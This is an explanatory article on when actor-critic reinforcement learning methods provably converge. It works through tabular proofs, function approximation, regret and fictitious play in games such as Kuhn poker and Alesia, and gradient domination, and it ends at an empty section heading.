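# Convergence of actor-critic methods: from tabular proofs to partially observable games

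## What are actor-critic methods, and what does it mean for them to converge?

Actor-critic methods are algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. Each method trains two components together, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. The critic estimates future reward, and the algorithm uses that estimate to decide how to change the actor.

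The design dates from the early 1980s, and many of today's neural-network learners use it. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) used a popular variant called soft actor-critic to train a simulated robot, which ran after about 200,000 steps of experience. They also point out that standard soft actor-critic with neural networks has no convergence guarantee. It often works, but nobody has proved that its learning must settle, or that it must settle on a good policy.

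*On Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Konda and Tsitsiklis, 2003) presents actor-critic methods as a combination of two older designs. Actor-only methods use simulated experience to estimate how a small change in the policy would affect the reward, then adjust the policy to increase it. These estimates are noisy, and the algorithm discards them whenever the policy changes. Critic-only methods learn value estimates and choose the action with the highest one. A good approximation of the values need not yield a good policy, so guarantees for these methods are scarce. An actor-critic method changes the policy in small steps, like an actor-only method, and uses the critic's accumulated estimates to reduce the noise.

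### States, rewards and values

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ with probability $\pi(a|s)$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$. The probabilities of $s'$ depend only on $s$ and $a$, which is called the Markov property. The agent's goal is to find a policy $\pi$ that maximizes the expected total reward. Each reward is usually multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay.

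Three quantities describe how well a policy does:

- $V^\pi(s)$, the state value, is the expected total reward from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$.
- $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the action value, is the same expectation when the agent takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. It equals the expected value of $r + \gamma V^\pi(s')$.
- $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, the advantage, is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

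Kuhn poker, a toy game that Harold Kuhn devised in 1950, is small enough to illustrate all of this with numbers. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) gives the rules. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a deck of three, here a jack, a queen and a king. The third card stays hidden. Player 1 passes or bets one more chip, and player 2 then does the same. If player 1 passes and player 2 bets, player 1 decides once more. A player who passes after a bet folds and loses one chip. A player who bets after a bet calls, and the higher card wins two chips in the showdown. After two passes, the higher card wins one chip.

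Suppose player 2 holds the king and player 1 has bet. Calling wins 2 chips for certain and folding loses 1, so the action values are 2 and −1. If player 2 calls half the time, the state value is 0.5, the advantage of calling is 1.5 and the advantage of folding is −1.5.

### The policy gradient theorem

Let the policy have adjustable parameters $\theta$, and let $J(\theta)$ be its expected total reward from the start. The policy gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises $J$ fastest. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that

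$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The factor $d^\pi(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$, with later visits discounted, so states that the agent rarely reaches contribute little to the gradient. The factor $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a|s)$ describes how the probability of action $a$ changes with the parameters, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking that action in state $s$.

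The formula is useful because it contains no derivative of $d^\pi$, even though changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits. The proof starts from $V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)Q^\pi(s,a)$ and applies the product rule, which gives one term with the derivative of $\pi_\theta$ and one with the derivative of $Q^\pi$. But $Q^\pi$ depends on $\theta$ only through the value of the next state, so its derivative is the discounted average of the derivative of $V^\pi(s')$ over next states. Repeating this expansion for later states leaves a sum of terms of the form $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta\,Q^\pi$, one for each future state, weighted by the discounted probability of reaching it. Those weights add up to $d^\pi$. An agent can therefore estimate the gradient by acting and recording what happens, without a model of its environment.

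Two rewritings turn the theorem into an algorithm. First, an agent samples likely actions more often, and dividing by $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ corrects for this. Since $\nabla\pi/\pi=\nabla\log\pi$, each sampled action contributes $Q^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$. Second, the action probabilities in a state always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0, and subtracting any function of the state from $Q^\pi$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Subtracting $V^\pi(s)$ replaces the action value with the advantage and usually reduces the noise.

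### One pass through the loop

The simplest actor-critic algorithm keeps an estimate $V_w(s)$ with its own parameters $w$ as the critic, and repeats four steps.

1. Act. In state $s$, sample an action $a$ from the actor, then observe the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. Compute the temporal-difference error $\delta = r + \gamma V_w(s') - V_w(s)$, the gap between what the critic predicted and what one step of experience, plus the critic's own estimate for the next state, suggests.
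3. Update the critic: $w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,\delta\,\nabla_w V_w(s)$.
4. Update the actor: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha_\theta\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a|s)$.

If the critic were exact, the expected value of $\delta$ after taking $a$ in $s$ would be the advantage, $Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$. The fourth step would then follow the policy gradient on average, provided the states occur in the proportions given by $d^\pi$.

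The critic is never exact while it learns. Step 2 trains one estimate partly on another, which is called bootstrapping, so errors in one pass to the other. If $V_w(s')$ is too high by one chip, $\delta$ is too high by $\gamma$ chips, and the actor update credits the action with reward that will never arrive. *On the Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Method for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats the procedure as gradient ascent in biased directions, with a bias that shrinks as the critic gets more updates between actor steps. Many convergence proofs get a similar effect from two-timescale step sizes, which make the actor learn ever more slowly relative to the critic. Neural-network versions add further techniques. For example, Vernade and colleagues' robot stored its last 100,000 transitions and updated both the actor and the critic from random batches of 256.

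We can illustrate an update with player 2's king. The two actions have scores $\theta_{\text{call}}$ and $\theta_{\text{fold}}$, both initially 0, and the actor is a softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Both probabilities are therefore 0.5. The derivative of $\log\pi(\text{call})$ is $1-\pi(\text{call})=0.5$ with respect to $\theta_{\text{call}}$ and $-\pi(\text{fold})=-0.5$ with respect to $\theta_{\text{fold}}$. The step size is 0.4, and the critic has the correct value, 0.5.

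If the agent calls, the hand ends with a reward of 2, so $\delta=1.5$. The calling score rises by $0.4\times1.5\times0.5=0.3$ and the folding score falls by 0.3. The probability of calling becomes $1/(1+e^{-0.6})$, about 0.65. If the agent folds instead, $\delta$ is −1.5 and the gradient has the opposite signs, so the update is the same. Without a critic, the update would use the raw reward, so the scores would shift by 0.4 after a call and by 0.2 after a fold. The shift would still average 0.3, but its size would depend on which action the agent tried.

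### Hidden cards and a second learner

If player 2 holds a king and faces a bet, it can choose the best action without knowing player 1's card. If it holds a queen, the best action depends on that hidden card, so the Markov decision process no longer fits.

If player 1 never changes strategy, player 2 faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent receives observations instead of the state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the framework from operations research into artificial intelligence. If both players learn but lay their cards face up, they are in a Markov game, a decision process with several agents who all see the current state. In real Kuhn poker, the cards are hidden and both players can change strategy, so it is a partially observable game. Written as a tree of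 deals and moves, it is an extensive-form game with imperfect information.

What replaces the state is the information state, everything a player has observed and done so far. It groups the histories that the player cannot tell apart. For player 2 with a queen facing a bet, there are two such histories, one in which player 1 holds the jack and one in which player 1 holds the king, and the policy must use the same probabilities in both. The value of calling is an average over the two, weighted by how likely each is given the bet. It therefore depends on how player 1 plays. Against an opponent who bets only with kings, calling with the queen is worth −2. Against one who bets with every jack and every king, it is worth 0. (Game-solving algorithms often use the counterfactual value, which multiplies such an average by the probability that chance and the opponents lead to the information state.)

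With two learners there is also no single best policy to look for, since what is best for one depends on the other. The usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Kuhn poker has infinitely many, and they differ in one number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/3. As *AlphaExploitem* (2026) lists them, the probabilities of betting or calling are:

| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
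|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, opening move | $\alpha$ | 0 | $3\alpha$ |
| Player 1, after passing and facing a bet | 0 | $1/3+\alpha$ | 1 |
| Player 2, after a pass | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2, after a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

*Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) adds that there are no other equilibria. In every equilibrium, player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Both players sometimes bluff with the jack, so a learner that can only output one fixed action per information state cannot play an equilibrium.

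Exploitability measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, 2009) defines it for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It is the sum of what each player would earn with a best response to the other's current policy. Suppose both players play honestly, betting or calling only with the king. They break even, but player 1 could earn 1/6 of a chip per hand by bluffing with the jack, and player 2 could earn 1/3 by bluffing with the jack after a pass. The exploitability of honest play is therefore half a chip. At an equilibrium the two best-response values are −1/18 and 1/18, so the exploitability is zero.

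### Tables, linear functions and networks

The equilibrium table above is a tabular policy because it holds a separate number for each of Kuhn poker's 12 information states. A tabular critic for action values needs 24 numbers, one for each action in each information state. In either table, changing one entry leaves the others unchanged.

Function approximation instead computes policies or values from shared parameters. A simple linear actor for Kuhn poker could have seven inputs, three that mark the card and four that mark the betting so far. Each input has one weight, so the actor has 7 parameters instead of 12. It adds the card's weight to the betting's weight and turns the sum into a probability of betting. A neural network with the same seven inputs and two hidden layers of 128 units has 17,794 parameters, with 1,024 in the first layer, 16,512 in the second and 258 in the output. *Actor-Critic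 Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues, 2018) used these hidden layer sizes for poker.

The network is far larger than the table it replaces, so size clearly does not distinguish the two here. Size would matter in a real game. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, put two-player limit Texas Hold'em at about $3.19\times10^{14}$ information states. No ordinary computer could store a table that long, while the same network with, say, 100 inputs and three outputs would need 29,827 parameters.

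The difference that matters for proofs is that the linear actor shares weights between situations. Raising the jack's weight makes player 2 bet more often with a jack after a pass and also call more often with a jack after a bet. In equilibrium, player 2 bets more often with a jack than with a queen after a pass (1/3 against 0), which requires a larger weight for the jack. After a bet, player 2 calls more often with a queen than with a jack, which requires a larger weight for the queen. No choice of the seven weights meets both requirements, so the linear actor cannot represent any equilibrium of Kuhn poker, or even come arbitrarily close to one, however long it trains. Giving it twelve inputs, one for each combination of card and betting, removes the conflict but turns the actor into a table.

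### Where learning settles, and which policy settles there

"Convergence" can refer to several outcomes in this literature. For actor-critic methods, it usually means convergence to a stationary point, a setting of the parameters at which the policy gradient is zero. Sutton and colleagues proved this for an idealized algorithm in which the critic finishes fitting before every actor step. They describe the outcome as a locally optimal policy, but the theorem shows only that the gradient tends to zero. That can also happen at a saddle point, where changing the parameters in some direction would still improve the policy.

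The gradient can be nearly zero even when the policy is terrible. In the example of the king, suppose bad luck early in training has pushed the probability of calling down to 0.01. Calling is still three chips better than folding, so this policy is almost the worst available. But learning is now about 25 times slower, because the average step in the calling score is $0.4\times0.01\times0.99\times3$, or about 0.012, compared with 0.3 when calling and folding were equally likely.

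A stronger theorem would guarantee convergence to the best policy of all, or at least to the best policy the representation allows. These are the same for a table, which can hold any policy, but they differ for the seven-weight actor, because even a perfect optimizer could find only the best policy that seven weights can express. A claim of "global optimality" under function approximation should therefore specify whether the policy is the best of all policies or only of those the actor can represent.

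Convergence to an equilibrium is a different kind of problem, because the players are not all trying to increase the same quantity. An example is player 2's decision when holding the queen and facing a bet. In equilibrium, player 1 opens with a bet three times as often with the king as with the jack, so a bet means a king with probability 3/4. Calling therefore wins 2 chips a quarter of the time and loses 2 otherwise, for an average of −1, and folding also loses 1 chip. Both actions have zero advantage, so as long as player 1's strategy stays fixed, player 2's gradient at this decision is zero at every calling probability and does not favour the equilibrium value of 1/3. Other values fail because they give player 1 a reason to change strategy. If player 2 calls more often than 1/3, player 1 should stop bluffing with the jack, and if player 2 calls less often, player 1 should bluff with it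 every time.

Two learners who keep reacting to each other in this way may cycle. When player 1 bluffs a lot, player 2 learns to call. Player 1 then learns to stop bluffing, player 2 learns to fold, and bluffing becomes profitable again. Each policy keeps changing, though its average over time may be close to equilibrium. A convergence theorem for games must therefore specify which policy, or iterate, it concerns. Last-iterate convergence means that the current policy approaches the solution. Average-iterate convergence concerns the average of all policies so far. Best-iterate convergence means only that some policy during training comes close to the solution, which is awkward in practice because someone must then find that policy. This is hard in large games because, according to Zinkevich and colleagues, computing exploitability in a full-sized game is generally intractable.

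The same distinction matters for a single agent. Sutton and colleagues proved that the gradient tends to zero along the whole sequence of policies. Konda and Tsitsiklis proved a weaker result for a more realistic algorithm, in which the critic learns alongside the actor. They showed that the lower limit of the gradient's size is zero, so the actor comes arbitrarily close to stationarity infinitely often but may move away in between.

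Both theorems describe only the limit of infinitely many updates, so they don't bound how long convergence takes. Later work often states a convergence rate or, equivalently, a sample complexity, which is the number of interactions needed to reach a given error $\varepsilon$.

### Regret and equilibrium

For two-player zero-sum games there is a standard route to an equilibrium that sidesteps the circling. It goes through regret, how much more a player would have earned with the best fixed policy in hindsight. In a single-agent problem the comparison is with the optimal policy, which never changes. In a game it is with the best single policy against whatever the opponents actually did. If $u_1$ is player 1's expected payoff and $\sigma_1^t$ and $\sigma_2^t$ are the two players' policies in round $t$, player 1's average regret after $T$ rounds is

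$$R_1=\max_{\sigma_1}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2^t)-u_1(\sigma_1^t,\sigma_2^t)\right].$$

Zinkevich and colleagues state a well-known theorem linking regret to equilibrium. If both players' average regrets in a zero-sum game are below $\varepsilon$, then their average policies form a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating. So when both average regrets go to zero, the average policies approach equilibrium.

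Let $\bar u$ be player 1's average payoff over the $T$ rounds. A fixed policy $\sigma_1$ earns the same average payoff against player 2's policies $\sigma_2^t$ as it earns against their average, so player 1's regret is the best-response value against player 2's average policy, minus $\bar u$. Player 2's average payoff is $-\bar u$, so player 2's regret is the best-response value against player 1's average policy, plus $\bar u$. Adding the two regrets cancels $\bar u$ and leaves the sum of the two best-response values, which is the exploitability of the average policies. If each regret is below $\varepsilon$, the exploitability is below $2\varepsilon$.

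The argument doesn't depend on how the players learn, so it would apply to an actor-critic method, as to any other algorithm, if someone proved that the method's regret vanishes.

In a game with several moves, the average weights each round's probabilities at an information state by how likely the player's own earlier moves were to lead there. Suppose player 1 holds a queen. In round one, the player always passes at first and folds to any bet. In round two, the player passes only a fifth of the time but always calls if a bet follows. The average calling probability is $0.2/1.2$, or 1/6, whereas a plain average would give 1/2. An algorithm with a table can keep the running sums for this average entry by entry. A neural network has no such entries, and Srinivasan and colleagues note that averaging may then require large stores of past data.

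Zinkevich and colleagues also gave an algorithm with a convergence rate, counterfactual regret minimization, which keeps a table of regrets and raises the probability of actions the player regrets not having taken. Its average regret is at most $\Delta\,|I|\sqrt{|A|}/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds, where $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs, $|I|$ the player's number of information states and $|A|$ the largest number of actions at any of them. In Kuhn poker these are 4, 6 and 2, which makes the bound about $34/\sqrt T$. Under this bound, guaranteeing that both players' regrets are below 0.01 of a chip takes about 11.5 million rounds, and halving the error takes four times as many. This is the worst case, and actual runs can be much faster. The guarantee covers only the average policy, not the final one, which Neller and Lanctot call the point that people most often misunderstand about the algorithm.

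The cancellation of $\bar u$ requires two players with opposite payoffs. Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, observes that the guarantees are less well understood in games with more players or payoffs that do not sum to zero, even though the same algorithm has produced winning programs for three-player poker.

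## Who said that only tabular methods converge, and is it true?

The claim has two main published sources, which concern different problems. In 2003 Konda and Tsitsiklis wrote that theoretical understanding of actor-critic methods had been "limited to the case of lookup table representations" of policies and values. They were referring to a 1999 proof by Konda and Vivek Borkar for a single agent in a Markov decision process. Konda and Borkar stored both the actor and the critic in tables and made the actor learn on a slower timescale than the critic.

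In context, the sentence describes the theory before Konda and Tsitsiklis's own result. Their article proves convergence for a critic that is linear in its parameters, and the theorem extends to continuous states and actions, which a table cannot hold. They had presented a preliminary version at a conference in 1999, and Sutton and colleagues independently reached the same central idea at about the same time. By about 2000, convergence proofs for a single agent were no longer restricted to tables, some three years before the sentence appeared in a journal.

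The second source is from Srinivasan and colleagues, who in 2018 reviewed work on agents that learn from their own experience without access to the other agents' policies. They noted that others had recently studied actor-critics in multiagent games of this kind, that they themselves were focusing on partially observable environments, and that "only tabular methods are known to converge". It isn't clear from the grammar whether the last remark refers to the earlier work or to partially observable games in general. Either way, it is about several agents learning at once, so it doesn't contradict the single-agent theorems.

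The remark also does not imply that every tabular method converges. The same paper's original abstract claimed "previously unknown convergence guarantees" for the one-shot and tabular cases. A revised version drops that phrase and says that the paper's own tabular variants may not converge to a Nash equilibrium.

### Fictitious play with an actor and a critic

Julien Pérolat co-wrote both the 2018 remark and the work behind it. *Actor-Critic Fictitious Play in Simultaneous Move Multistage Games* (Perolat, Piot and Pietquin, 2018) combined the actor-critic design with fictitious play, a much older procedure from game theory.

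George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. Two players repeat a game, and in each round both choose a best response to the opponent's average play so far. If $x_n$ is a player's average play after $n$ rounds and $b_n$ is the best response chosen in round $n$, then

$$x_n=x_{n-1}+\frac1n\,(b_n-x_{n-1}).$$

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved the same in 1996 for games where all players receive identical payoffs. But Shapley had already found a game in 1964 where the averages cycle forever.

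To compute a best response, a player must know the game's payoffs and what the opponent has been doing. Leslie and Collins (2004) removed that requirement for repeated one-shot games. In their actor-critic process, a player observes only the reward that follows its own action, and they showed that the process is a form of fictitious play. Perolat and colleagues extended the idea to multistage games, in which players choose their actions simultaneously in each state and never return to a state they have left. Every player sees the current state, so the only thing hidden from a player is the opponent's current move.

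A scheme of this type needs two tables per player, one for the action values $Q^i(s,a)$ and one for the policy $\pi^i(a|s)$. After player $i$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives $r^i$ and arrives in $s'$, the critic's update is

$$Q^i(s,a)\leftarrow Q^i(s,a)+\alpha_n\Big[r^i+\sum_{b}\pi^i(b|s')\,Q^i(s',b)-Q^i(s,a)\Big].$$

The actor then moves a small part of the way towards a best response to the critic's values:

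$$\pi^i(\cdot|s)\leftarrow\pi^i(\cdot|s)+\beta_n\big[B_\tau(Q^i(s,\cdot))-\pi^i(\cdot|s)\big].$$

Here $B_\tau$ is a smoothed best response, the softmax of the scores $Q^i(s,a)/\tau$. A small temperature $\tau$ puts nearly all the probability on the best action but leaves every action some chance of being tried.

The step size $\beta_n$ shrinks faster than $\alpha_n$, so the critic can track the opponent's current policy. That policy is a running average of the opponent's past best responses. A player who responds to the critic is therefore responding approximately to the opponent's average play, as fictitious play requires, without observing the opponent's policy or rewards. The actor also already holds the average policy, so no separate averaging is needed at the end.

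Unlike a policy-gradient step, the actor's step is not proportional to the probability of the action it favours. If the earlier player with a king calls only 1% of the time, one step towards the exact best response, with $\beta_n=0.1$ and a correct critic, raises the probability of calling to about 11%. But the critic must first learn that calling is good, which takes a while if the player hardly ever calls.

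### The theorem and the game of Alesia

Perolat and colleagues proved that their method converges towards a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum multistage games and in cooperative ones. Ordinary fictitious play was already known to work in these two classes. Play in a multistage game can't return to an earlier state, which lets the proof work backwards from the end. In a final state, the players face a one-shot game with fixed payoffs. Once play there has settled, the states just before it also become one-shot games with nearly fixed payoffs, and so on back to the start. If play could loop, the value of each state would depend on others that were still changing, and there would be no last state to begin from.

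The test game was Alesia, whose rules Fatès (2018) gives in *A pedagogical example*. Each player starts with, say, 50 soldiers and secretly commits at least one to every battle. The larger force pushes the front one step towards the opponent, and both sides lose the soldiers they committed. With Fatès's settings, a player wins by pushing the front three steps from the centre, and the game is a draw if both armies run out first. In his sample game, player B wins in the ninth battle with two soldiers left against one.

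Every battle in Alesia uses up soldiers, so no position can recur and the game is multistage. Players also need to randomize their moves. As Fatès points out, an opponent who knows you always open with 4 soldiers will send 5, and one who knows you always open with 20 will send 1 and accept the loss.

A small endgame shows the updates at work. Suppose each player has three soldiers left and player A needs one more step to win. Working out the rest of the game gives player A's expected result, with 1 for a win and 0 for a draw:

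| | B sends 1 | B sends 2 | B sends 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A sends 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A sends 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If A sends one soldier against B's three, A loses the battle but B has no soldiers left, so A's two remaining soldiers win the next two battles. In equilibrium, A sends one soldier or all three with equal probability and wins half the games.

Suppose B sends three soldiers with probability 0.7 and two with probability 0.3. A's critic approaches 0.7, 0 and 0.3 for sending one, two and three soldiers. With $\tau=0.1$, the smoothed best response sends one soldier 98% of the time. If A's actor was at the equilibrium and $\beta_n=0.1$, its probability of sending one soldier rises from 0.50 to about 0.55. B then does better by sending three soldiers less often, which moves its probability of sending three back towards one half. The two policies keep changing in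 response to each other, but by smaller and smaller amounts as the steps shrink.

Pérolat and colleagues ran the method on Alesia both with tables and with function approximation, but the theorem covers only the tabular version. Pérolat's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same distinction in its abstract, which states that the algorithm "provably converges" in the two classes of multistage games and "empirically converges" with function approximation on Alesia. Success in one game is weak evidence that the method can converge with function approximation. Alesia is also small enough not to need approximation. With 50 soldiers a side, there are at most 13,005 combinations of the two armies and the front, and a player's table of action values has about 325,000 entries.

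### What happened to the multiagent claim after 2018

Later theorems removed the multistage restriction but were still tabular. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) presents a 2020 result by Sayin and colleagues for two-player zero-sum stochastic games (also called Markov games), in which play may return to a state any number of times. Each player keeps beliefs about the opponent's strategy and about the action values. The value beliefs change more slowly, so each state resembles a fixed one-shot game long enough for fictitious play to work there. The beliefs converge to an equilibrium if play visits every state infinitely often and the step sizes meet certain conditions.

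*Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions* (2022) extends the approach to players who don't know how the game moves between states and who receive noisy payoffs. It covers discounted games that are either zero-sum or identical-interest (all players have the same payoff). The limit is a regularized equilibrium, which is an equilibrium of a game whose payoffs include the smoothing term. It need not be an exact equilibrium of the original game.

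*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) gives each player two critics, a fast one for responding to immediate payoffs and a slow one for long-term values. It has guarantees for the same two classes of game and lists function approximation as future work, so the 2018 remark still holds, at least in this line of work.

Taken literally, though, the claim was already too strong. Perkins, Mertikopoulos and Leslie had proved in *Game-theoretical control with continuous action sets* (2014) that an actor-critic algorithm converges to equilibrium in one-shot potential games, where a single function tracks every player's incentive to deviate. Their players choose from a continuum of actions, so a policy is a probability distribution that doesn't fit in a finite table. Earlier in 2018, Kaiqing Zhang and colleagues had proved convergence with linear function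 approximation for cooperating agents who all see the state and exchange information over a network. Neither result involves opponents with hidden information, which was the subject of Srinivasan and colleagues' paper.

### Two single-agent proofs that do depend on a table

Single-agent theory moved beyond the tabular case around 2000. The broader claim that only tabular methods converge probably still sounds right partly because two well-known algorithms have proofs that apply only to the tabular case.

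One is soft actor-critic, the method that trained the walking robot. Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced it in 2018 together with a convergence proof for an idealized procedure, soft policy iteration. The agent maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, $\tau$ times the entropy of its policy in each state visited, and the procedure alternates two steps:

1. Evaluate the current policy exactly, bonus included. Each sweep over the table multiplies the largest possible error by at most $\gamma$, so the estimates converge.
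2. In every state separately, replace the policy with the closest available match to probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$.

The old policy is among the candidates in the second step, so the new one scores at least as well against the old values in every state. Applying this inequality at each later state shows that the new policy's true values are also at least as high everywhere. The values therefore never fall from one round to the next, and because they are bounded, they converge. Haarnoja and colleagues conclude that, with a finite number of actions, the limit is the best policy in the allowed class when the bonus is included. In the king example, where calling earns 2 and folding −1, the procedure with $\tau=1$ settles on calling 95% of the time, although always calling would earn more chips.

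The algorithm people run in practice carries out neither step in full. It takes gradient steps on batches of stored experience, and because each network uses the same parameters for all states, improving the policy in one state may worsen it in another. Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledge that the exact procedure is practical only with tables. The proof is sound, but it covers that exact procedure rather than the algorithm that made the method popular.

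The other case is a proof in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2012) by Thomas Degris, Martha White and Richard Sutton. They considered an agent that improves one policy using data from another, the behaviour policy. The exact gradient of their objective includes a hard-to-estimate term for how changing the policy changes the action values. They dropped this term and argued that a small enough step along the rest of the gradient would never make the policy worse. They later published an erratum restricting this result to tabular policies.

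A made-up example shows why. An agent enters room A or room B and then goes left or right. The reward is 1 for going left in A, 2 for going right in B, and 0 otherwise. The actor must use the same probability of going left in both rooms, and the behaviour policy entered A three times out of four. Half of the recorded decisions are then at the entrance, 3/8 in A and 1/8 in B. The shortened update weights left by $3/8\times1$ and right by $1/8\times2$, so it always raises the probability of going left. Eventually A becomes the better room to enter, and the agent ends up with a reward of 1 when it could have had 2.

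The missing term accounts for how the second choice affects the value of being at the entrance. With this term included, and all choices equally likely at the start, the comparison becomes 0.625 for left against 0.75 for right, and the agent learns to enter B and go right. A table avoids the conflict because it has separate entries for A and B, so the agent can learn to go left in A and right in B, however often the data include each room.

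In 2018, Ehsan Imani, Eric Graves and Martha White derived a gradient formula that restores the missing effect by reweighting the states. In 2020, Shangtong Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-timescale off-policy actor-critic with function approximation converges. The restriction to tables therefore applies to the 2012 argument, not to off-policy learning in general.

### Verdict by setting

| Setting | Is it true that only tabular actor-critics have convergence proofs? |
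|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | No, not since about 2000, although the early theorems promise only a stationary point |
| One agent learning from another policy's data | True of the corrected 2012 proof, but not of the field since 2020 |
| Soft actor-critic | True of the original proof, which does not cover the neural-network version |
| Several agents who all see the state | Largely true of the fictitious-play methods for Markov games, with exceptions in cooperative and one-shot settings |
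| Several agents with hidden information | In 2018 even a table did not guarantee that Srinivasan and colleagues' variants would reach equilibrium |

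## Why does a table make convergence provable, and what is lost without it?

Each entry in a table can change independently of the others, so a tabular critic can always represent the exact values, and repeated updates must approach them. A tabular actor can improve its policy in one state without making it worse in another. The strongest convergence proofs for a single agent rely on these two facts, and both can fail when states share parameters, even in problems with only two or three states.

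### Why a tabular critic finds the right values

Suppose the policy $\pi$ stays fixed while the critic learns. The Bellman operator $T^\pi$ turns any table of guesses $Q$ into a new table:

$$(T^\pi Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,Q(s',a').$$

Here $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. The true values $Q^\pi$ are the one table that the operator leaves unchanged. Each new entry is a reward plus $\gamma$ times an average of old entries. If two tables differ by at most $e$ in any entry, their averages also differ by at most $e$, so the new tables differ by at most $\gamma e$. Such a map is called a contraction. Because $Q^\pi$ stays unchanged, each application multiplies the largest error in any other table by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$, 22 applications reduce it to less than a tenth of its original size.

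This is why bootstrapping does no lasting harm in a table. The estimates inherit each other's errors, but discounting shrinks the inherited part every time. An agent without a model of its environment cannot apply $T^\pi$ directly, so it moves one entry a small step towards a sampled target. With suitable step sizes, the sampling noise averages out as long as the agent keeps updating every entry. The argument also requires that the critic can store $T^\pi Q$, which could be any list of numbers, and only a critic as flexible as a table can always store it.

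The actor's half of the proof uses the same argument as soft policy iteration. If the values are exact, improving the policy separately in every state never lowers the value of any state. Ordinary policy iteration omits the bonus for randomness and chooses the best action in every state after each exact evaluation. Each round multiplies the largest gap to the optimal values by at most $\gamma$.

### Gradient domination

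A policy-gradient method takes small steps and comes to rest where the slope is zero. Expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, even for a table, so general optimization theory promises only a stationary point. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, used a property known as gradient domination to get further. An objective $J$ has it if, for some constant $C$ and every setting of the parameters $\theta$,

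$$J^*-J(\theta)\le C\,G(\theta),$$

where $J^*$ is the best achievable value and $G(\theta)$ measures how steeply $J$ can still rise from $\theta$. Where the slope is zero, the shortfall must be zero too, which rules out bad stationary points.

The proof for tables is short when the parameters are the action probabilities themselves. It starts from an identity, the performance difference lemma:

$$J^*-J(\pi)=\sum_s d^{\pi^*}(s)\sum_a \pi^*(a|s)\,A^\pi(s,a).$$

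The shortfall of $\pi$ equals the advantages, measured by $\pi$'s own values, that the optimal policy $\pi^*$ would pick up in the states it visits. Replacing these by the largest advantage in each state can only increase the right-hand side. Multiplying and dividing by $d^\pi(s)$ then gives

$$J^*-J(\pi)\le\Big[\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{d^{\pi}(s)}\Big]\sum_s d^\pi(s)\max_a A^\pi(s,a).$$

The last sum is the slope $G$, the rate at which reward starts to rise when the policy shifts towards its best action in every state at once. This shift is always possible with a table, but may not be possible when the actor's parameters are shared between states.

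The ratio in brackets, the distribution mismatch coefficient, plays the role of $C$. It is finite only if $\pi$ reaches every state that the optimal policy reaches, and even then it can be enormous. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of $H+2$ states in which one of four actions leads towards the only reward, at the far end. If the policy chooses that action with probability below $1/4$ in every state, the gradient is exponentially small in $H$. For $H=600$, their bound puts the gradient below $10^{-71}$, small enough to pass a stopping test based on the gradient alone, while the policy falls short of the optimum by at least 75 times the reward for a single success.

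The usual remedy is to let episodes start in every state with some positive probability, which keeps the ratio bounded but is often impossible outside a simulator. With this condition and exact gradients, Agarwal and colleagues proved that gradient ascent on the probabilities finds a nearly optimal policy in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. The guarantee applies to the best policy found along the way. The bound is loose. For 10 equally likely start states, 5 actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and an error of 0.1, it is about 29 trillion steps.

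### Softmax tables converge, but sometimes absurdly slowly

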